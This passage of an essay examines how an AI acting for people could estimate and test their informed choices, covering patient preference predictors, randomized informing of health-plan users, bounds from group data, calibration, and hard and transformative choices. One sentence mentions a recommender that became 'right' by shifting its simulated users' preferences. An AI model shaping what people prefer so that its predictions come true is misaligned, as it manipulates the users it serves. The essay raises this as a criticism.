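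In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported the use of predictors, but they generally thought that surrogates should decide how to use the prediction. The other five would not use one, because they had based their decisions on the patient's best interests rather than on what the patient would have chosen. Some surrogates worried that hospitals might use predictors to refuse expensive care. Critics have also warned that relatives may feel unable to contradict a computer's prediction, although the surrogates in the study by Thiha and colleagues seem to have done so often.

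### Accurate predictions of uninformed choices

Nearly all these accuracy figures measure whether a prediction matches what someone said about an imagined situation. That answer may itself be uninformed.

Meier and colleagues asked 1,469 older Swiss adults how likely a 70-year-old is to survive to hospital discharge after resuscitation outside a hospital. The true figure is below 8%. Only 9.3% of participants picked the right range, "0–25%", from four options. Random guessing would have led 25% of them to pick it, so most people were too optimistic, not just unsure. Those who picked the right range were 18 percentage points more likely to refuse resuscitation, after adjustment for age, education, health and other characteristics.

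If the whole difference came from knowledge, informing everyone else would raise refusals by about 0.907 × 18 = 16 points, from 35% to 51%, and the majority in favour of resuscitation would disappear. This calculation is rough because the informed people may have differed in other ways. But Meier and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which most patients declined resuscitation after researchers told them the odds.

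A predictor trained on the uninformed answers would reproduce the mistake, and would score well if tested against those same answers. Always predicting "resuscitate" would match about 65% of people's stated choices but perhaps only 49% of their informed ones. The remedy is to explain the odds before collecting answers, for instance with a decision aid, and to check that people understand them. The question should also describe the alternative. The Swiss survey didn't mention comfort care, so some people may have said yes because refusing sounded like being abandoned.

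A stated choice can also be the wrong target when it comes from a phobia rather than a false belief. Earp and colleagues discuss a patient who always refused injections because of a morbid fear of needles. They think a P4 should predict the treatment that fits her deeper values, which may mean giving her medicine through a drip now that she is unconscious. This seems right if she would have been glad to lose the phobia. But the prediction would count as wrong in an accuracy test based on her past answers. The approach would also be easy to abuse, since anyone who disagrees with a patient can call her reason a fear. The developers should therefore state which of a patient's reasons the predictor ignores, and ideally the patient should have agreed to this.

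People can also be wrong about how they will feel once they are ill. Wilkinson and colleagues discuss a case based on Hannah Jones, a British girl with heart failure who refused a transplant. She later accepted one, and at 18 said she was glad she had changed her mind. A model that predicted her refusal would have been accurate at first and wrong later. *Patient preference predictors revisited* makes the related criticism that existing designs reduce patients to a few general preferences and ignore the setting, the timing and the people around them. For example, a patient might accept a ventilator for a week but not for a year.

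If people misjudge what they will want when ill, a predictor trained on their forecasts will repeat the error, and checking it against more of their forecasts won't reveal it. Wilkinson and colleagues describe a proposed "digital life model" that would combine a simulation of the person with data on how similar people expected to feel and how they responded once in the situation. If many people who had dreaded life with a disability later found it acceptable, the model would adjust a healthy person's forecast accordingly.

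Such data can come only from people who were later able to say what they wanted. This excludes patients who died or never regained the ability to decide, a group that includes many of the patients who need a surrogate to choose for them.

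## How can an estimate be tested when the informed choice is never observed?

Nobody can check a prediction about a patient who dies without waking. Predictions about the health-plan user are easier to test, because the company can inform similar users and see what they choose. This tests predictions of Y(k), the choice after one particular package of information, but not of Y(full), the choice after all the relevant information, so part of any estimate rests on assumption.

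### Inform a random sample

The test has four steps:

1. For every user, the AI records a prediction of her choice after a particular package, such as the sentence giving her risk.
2. It picks some users at random and gives them that package.
3. It compares their choices with its predictions.
4. If the predictions were good enough, it uses the same method for the users it did not inform.

Recording the predictions first prevents anyone from adjusting them afterwards. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) does this with Baltimore residents. The researchers registered their test in advance, then gave language models each resident's earlier survey answers and had the models predict that resident's answers to new questions.

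Picking users at random matters because those who ask for details may differ from those who don't. The sample should also come from situations where the AI will use its estimates. If a software agent renews insurance while people are asleep, it could show a random tenth of them the package the next morning, before the purchase becomes final, and ask what they would have chosen.

In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) compared predictions with individual people's answers in this way. They had 391 people in the UK rate their agreement with a statement on each of three topics, such as universal basic income. Participants then read three online comments and rated the statement again. Six language models received each participant's details, first rating and the comments they had read, and predicted the second rating on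 a five-point scale.

The models' predictions were off by 0.64 to 0.90 points on average. GPT-5 Mini's average prediction was only 0.01 points from the real average because its overestimates and underestimates cancelled out, but its typical error for an individual was 0.82 points. A company that compared only the averages would have thought the model was an excellent predictor.

The models also needed each person's first rating. When they had to predict that too, all six produced systematically wrong second ratings. Leaving out demographic details and personality scores had no consistent effect. This is fairly good news for the health-plan case, because the AI can get the user's present choice from her purchase record.

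A good result applies only to the package the AI tested. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), 83 people discussed a topic with one of three chatbots. Of those who talked to a balanced chatbot, 31% changed their opinion, compared with 59% of those whose chatbot always disagreed with them. A predictor that did well on balanced conversations might do badly on one-sided ones. It would also need a new test for each new kind of choice, since success at predicting yearly insurance choices is little evidence that it can predict choices about surgery.

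### What group averages leave open

Suppose a company randomly assigns people to an informed or an uninformed group and asks each person only once, so that a first answer can't influence a second. If 30% of the uninformed group and 50% of the informed group choose plan A, how many people's choices would the information change?

Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so we can treat both percentages as facts about the same 100 people. Each of them belongs to one of four types:

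- c people choose plan A either way.
- d people choose plan B either way.
- a people choose plan B uninformed and plan A informed.
- b people choose plan A uninformed and plan B informed.

The people who choose plan A uninformed are types b and c, so b + c = 30. Those who choose it informed are types a and c, so a + c = 50. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives

a − b = 20.

The information therefore changes the choices of a + b = 20 + 2b people. The data don't reveal b, but it can't be below zero, and it can't be above 30 because only 30 people choose plan A when uninformed. So the number who change is between 20 and 80.

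| | Fewest changes | Most changes |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A either way | 30 | 0 |
| Plan B either way | 50 | 20 |
| Change from B to A | 20 | 50 |
| Change from A to B | 0 | 30 |
| Total who change | 20 | 80 |

Both columns fit the data perfectly, and so does everything in between. If p is the share choosing plan A uninformed and q the share choosing it informed, the general limits are

max(p − q, 0) ≤ b ≤ min(p, 1 − q).

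In *What's the Harm?* (2022), Kallus proves that these are the tightest limits such data allow, however many people take part. He wanted to know how many people a training scheme or a change to a website might harm when the average effect looks harmless. According to *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (2024), the true number of changes reaches either limit only in extreme cases, so it is probably somewhere inside the range, but the experiment can't show where.

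Knowing more about people can narrow the range. Suppose half of the users have savings, and the results for the two halves look like this:

| | Choose plan A uninformed | Choose plan A informed | Share who change |
|---|---|---|---|
| With savings | 10% | 90% | 80% to 100% |
| Without savings | 50% | 10% | 40% to 60% |
| Everyone | 30% | 50% | 60% to 80% |

The same formula gives the limits for each half, and averaging them gives the last row. The minimum share of people who change their choice is now 60%, three times the minimum in the first calculation.

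An assumption can narrow the range further. If information only ever moves people towards plan A, then b is zero and exactly 20% change. *Bounding the Effect of Persuasion with Monotonicity Assumptions* (Jun and Lee, 2025) uses assumptions of this kind to study televised election debates, and finds that even the upper limits on persuasion are modest. It may be reasonable to assume that an advert for plan A drives nobody to plan B. The assumption is less reasonable for balanced information, as the changes in both directions in the Norwegian blood-pressure trial suggest.

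So an AI that claims to predict individual changes can't prove it from group averages. It needs both of a person's choices.

### Accuracy when most people don't change

Once the company has both choices, it can count how often the AI was right, but that count can mislead. Of 1,000 users who receive the package, 800 might keep their plan and 200 might switch. Suppose one predictor repeats everyone's present choice and another tries to find the switchers. The first would be right about 800 users, or 80%, without identifying anyone who switched.

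| | Repeats the present choice | Looks for switchers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct for the 800 who stay | 800 | 680 |
| Correct for the 200 who switch | 0 | 120 |
| Overall accuracy | 80% | 80% |

The first predictor gives no information about informed choice. The second identifies 60% of the 200 people who would switch plans if informed, but half of the 240 people it picks out would stay. If the AI changed people's plans based on these predictions, it would move 120 people to the right plan and 120 to the wrong one, so the number of people on the right plan would stay the same. But if the AI used the predictions only to decide whom to inform, it could reach 120 of the 200 switchers by contacting 240 people. Accuracy should therefore be reported separately for people who switch and people who stay, and a predictor's value depends on how the AI uses it.

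Two models with similar overall error rates can make different kinds of errors. In a study by Chen and colleagues, language models predicted whether a reply would change an online poster's mind. GLM-4.7 was wrong 44% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 46%. But GLM-4.7 missed 62% of the real changes of mind, while Gemini missed only 16% because it predicted a change far too often.

That study was designed so that half of its replies had succeeded. If only 20% had, and GLM-4.7 made mistakes at the same rates, about three-quarters of the changes it predicted would be false. Its overall accuracy would be 66%, while predicting that nobody changes would be 80% accurate. A test should therefore use the rate of change that occurs in practice.

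Some users who switch after being informed would have switched anyway, and nobody could have predicted which ones. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026), people who answered the same questions ten days apart moved to the opposite side of the scale in 8.1% of cases. If 20% of informed users switch plans, and 8% of a control group that read something irrelevant also switch, the information probably accounts for only about 12 of the 20 percentage points.

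This inconsistency limits how accurate a predictor can be, but the limit is a little higher than the 8.1% disagreement rate suggests. If each answer has a chance e of differing from a person's usual one, two answers differ with probability 2e(1 − e). Setting this to 8.1% gives an e of about 4.2%. A predictor that always gave each person's usual answer would therefore be right about 96% of the time, compared with 92% for one that copied their previous answer.

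Simulated people also change sides at random, at a rate that may be higher or lower than the human rate. With one language model, the simpler simulations in the same study changed sides in 15% to 18% of cases, while with another, nearly all changed sides less often than people did. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026), trivial arguments persuaded simulated people that ran on a language model alone, but not a version with an explicit model of how its beliefs were connected. This is another reason to test every simulation with irrelevant text as a control.

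### Are the probabilities right?

It is often better for an AI to give a probability than a single answer. Its probabilities are calibrated if, among the users it gives a 70% chance of choosing plan A once informed, about 70% do so. Calibration alone isn't enough, because calibrated probabilities may not distinguish one user from another. In the example with 1,000 users, a predictor that gave everyone a 20% chance of switching would be perfectly calibrated.

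A better check sorts users by how much the AI expects the information to affect them. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (2023) uses this check in an experiment that sent students messages encouraging them to renew their financial aid. Nobody can verify the predicted effect for one student, who either gets the message or doesn't. But in a large group of students with similar predictions, comparing those who got the message with those who didn't gives a fair estimate of its average effect.

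For the health plans, the AI could sort 2,400 users into three equal groups and inform a random half of each. The results might be:

| Predicted rise in choosing plan A | Uninformed who choose it | Informed who choose it | Actual rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 40% | 42% | 2 points |
| 20 points | 30% | 43% | 13 points |
| 40 points | 20% | 44% | 24 points |

The AI has ranked the groups correctly, so its predictions contain some information about who will respond. But for every 10 points of difference it predicts, the real difference is only 5.5. Statisticians call this ratio, 0.55, the calibration slope. According to *Evaluating individualized treatment effect predictions* (2022), a slope below 1 means the predictions are too spread out, usually because the method has treated noise in its data as real differences. The AI can correct for this by shrinking its predictions, then check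 the corrected ones on new users.

This check needs only one choice from each person, but it confirms predictions only for groups and doesn't show which people within a group would change their choice.

### Is she glad afterwards?

If the AI has already acted for the user, it can ask her later whether she is glad it did. Her answer is evidence because she now knows more, such as how an insurance plan handles a claim. Other people's approval can be evidence too. In *Expecting the Unexpected*, Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015) imagine a funfair with a "Mystery Closet" that gives visitors an experience they have almost certainly never had. Thousands of people have tried it and all of them greatly valued it, so a newcomer has excellent reason to expect that she will too.

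The strength of this evidence depends on how often people would be glad anyway. Let the AI start with a 60% probability that plan A is what the user would have chosen if informed. Assume that 90% of users say they are glad when the AI got it right, and 75% when it got it wrong. If she says she is glad, Bayes' rule raises the probability to

(0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.75) = 64%.

That is hardly a change. If she says she isn't glad, the probability falls to 38%, so with numbers like these, a complaint is much stronger evidence than a compliment.

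People can end up glad of a choice they would not have made if informed. They adapt to what they have, and an AI that has explained why plan A suits the user may have persuaded her that it does. A predictor can also become right over time by changing what users prefer, as the recommender did with its simulated users. This likely happens because people often come to like what they see repeatedly, as *AI-assisted rational decision-making* (Villiger, 2026) points out.

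Users also rarely see the alternative. A user on plan A who stays healthy sees only that she saved 600, and might have been just as content on plan B. For cheap purchases, a company could test whether users would be as happy with the alternative by randomly giving consenting users either the option the AI picked or the other one. If 88% of those who got the AI's pick are glad and so are 86% of the rest, a user's being glad is almost no evidence that the estimate was right. For a single user, the AI can show her what the year would have been like under both plans and offer a free switch. If she then keeps plan A, that is better evidence for the estimate than her saying she is satisfied, though she may still stay out of habit.

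Even if she answers honestly, she is answering a slightly different question, because by then she knows whether she went to hospital. The AI had to estimate what she would choose before anyone knew that.

### When several methods agree

When the AI can't inform a user, it may compare several estimates of her choice. If a simulation, a choice model and the choices of informed peers all point to plan A, that seems reassuring. How reassuring depends on whether they would fail in the same cases. Take two methods that are each right for 80 of 100 users:

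| | Unrelated errors | Mostly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64 | 75 |
| Both wrong | 4 | 15 |
| They disagree | 32 | 10 |
| Chance that an agreed answer is right | 94% | 83% |

When the two methods share errors, they agree more often, but the second adds only three percentage points to the first. High agreement can therefore be a warning sign of shared errors.

Language models probably share many errors. Chen and colleagues found that models agreed with one another considerably more than any of them agreed with people. Pohl and colleagues found that participants differed widely over which comments were convincing, but each model tended to rank the same comments highly whichever participant it was simulating, and its rankings were almost unrelated to the participants' own. Using five models or a hundred simulated users can therefore produce a consensus that doesn't exist among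 people.

Methods that use different data can also share an assumption. For example, the estimates from a choice model and a language model may both depend on the user having believed the risk printed on her policy. The best remedy is to run all the methods on the users the company has informed and count how often the methods are wrong together. Disagreement is useful even without this count. If two methods give different plans, at least one is wrong, so the AI has a reason to ask the user.

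### Choices where neither option is better

The cases so far had a right answer, even if nobody could see it. Villiger divides choices into three kinds, and only the first clearly has one. In an easy choice, the person prefers one option or is indifferent, and AI can help her find this out faster and more accurately. In a hard choice, the options are what the philosopher Ruth Chang calls "on a par". Neither is better, but they aren't equally good, because they offer different kinds of value. In a transformative choice, the person can't know what an option is worth to her until she has experienced it.

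In Villiger's example of a hard choice, someone is deciding whether to become a physician and help people or a philosopher and pursue truth. If she were indifferent between the two careers, a small improvement to one, such as adding 500 a year to the philosopher's salary, would make it the better choice. If she is still torn after that, she did not consider the two careers equally good.

On Chang's view, someone whose options are on a par can commit to one, which gives her a new reason to prefer it, or drift into one without endorsing it. Her later behaviour doesn't show which she did. Villiger considers someone for whom tennis and soccer are on a par. If she commits to tennis, she will pick it again next time, just as if she had always preferred it. If she drifts into tennis, she may pick soccer next time, as if she were indifferent.

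This undermines the tests above. In an informed sample, some people would choose one career and some the other, and many would give the same answer if asked again. A predictor might even guess their choices well from their temperament or their parents' jobs. But a correct guess would not show that one option was better for them beforehand, and an AI that acted on it would take away the commitment that makes the choice theirs. Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, argues for this reason that AI can't resolve hard choices. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, adds that the design of agents that optimise several goals prevents them from even recognising hard choices.

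Philosophers disagree about whether parity exists. Some think that people who feel torn don't know something relevant, and that one option is in fact better. The small pay rise test can't separate the two explanations, because a person who lacks a relevant fact will also stay torn after the rise. An AI can first give the user more information. If she has considered the facts that usually decide such choices and still finds neither option better, the AI should present the choice as open. Villiger suggests that designers could program AI to flag likely cases of parity, such as those where the values differ in kind and neither option is better in every respect.

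### Choices that change the chooser

The argument about transformative choices comes from Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*. She considers someone deciding whether to have a first child by thinking about what it would be like:

1. To choose rationally in this way, the person must give at least a rough value to each outcome.
2. The value of having a child depends largely on what it is like for her.
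3. She can't know what it is like until she has a child.
4. So she can't give that outcome a value, and can't rationally choose on this basis, either for or against.

The third step draws on Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has lived in a black-and-white room. When she first sees red, she learns what seeing it is like. Paul thinks that parents' descriptions can't teach a childless person what having a child is like, any more than lectures could teach Mary what seeing red is like. Having a child may also replace the person's core preferences, so they may want different things afterwards than they did when they made the decision.

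Dougherty and colleagues reject the move from the third step to the fourth because someone can estimate how good an experience would be without knowing what it is like. Most people don't know what torture is like, but they can tell that it would be terrible. People can draw on testimony, on how others behave, and on similar experiences. A childless kindergarten teacher who loves looking after children has some evidence about how he would find parenthood. Dougherty and colleagues add that Paul's argument would rule out too much. Accepting a first date might one day lead to a child, so the argument would imply that no one can rationally choose to accept one.

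Paul anticipates that some people will appeal to surveys of parents' happiness. She finds it bizarre for a woman who has always thought a child would make her happy to decide against having one because the data predict otherwise. Dougherty and colleagues think this woman has simply learned something about how her wishes are likely to turn out. They accept that the evidence about parenthood is messy and that changing preferences make the decision difficult, but they think many decisions have these familiar problems. Sharadin (2015) also replies that reasonable expectations are enough for a rational choice.

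Villiger agrees with Paul and extends her argument to AI. A prediction can draw on how much other people valued parenthood, but those values may not be the user's. It can also draw on the user's own record, such as how often she watches videos of babies, but that record contains nothing about being a parent. Linking the two does require generalising from other people, but so does nearly every prediction of an informed choice, and the informed sample can show whether the generalisation works. The reply by Dougherty and colleagues seems stronger when people's experiences are similar than when they vary as much as they do with parenthood.

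An AI can still estimate Y(k), what a childless user would choose after reading a fair selection of parents' accounts. A company could test the estimate by giving the accounts to a random sample of childless users and recording what they say they would do. But the AI can't put the experience of being a parent into a package. If "all the relevant information" includes what it is like to be this child's parent, no childless person can ever make the fully informed choice.

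A user's later approval of her choice can't stand in for the informed choice that was never observed. Suppose most parents are glad they had children and most childless people are glad they didn't. Each group has adapted to its own life and hasn't lived the other. Nobody can assign parenthood at random to find out more. As Villiger says, better prediction can't settle how much weight to give the user's present preferences against those of the person she may become, because that is a question about values. The AI can give her separate estimates of what she would choose now after hearing from parents and of how people like her felt years later, and let her weigh them.
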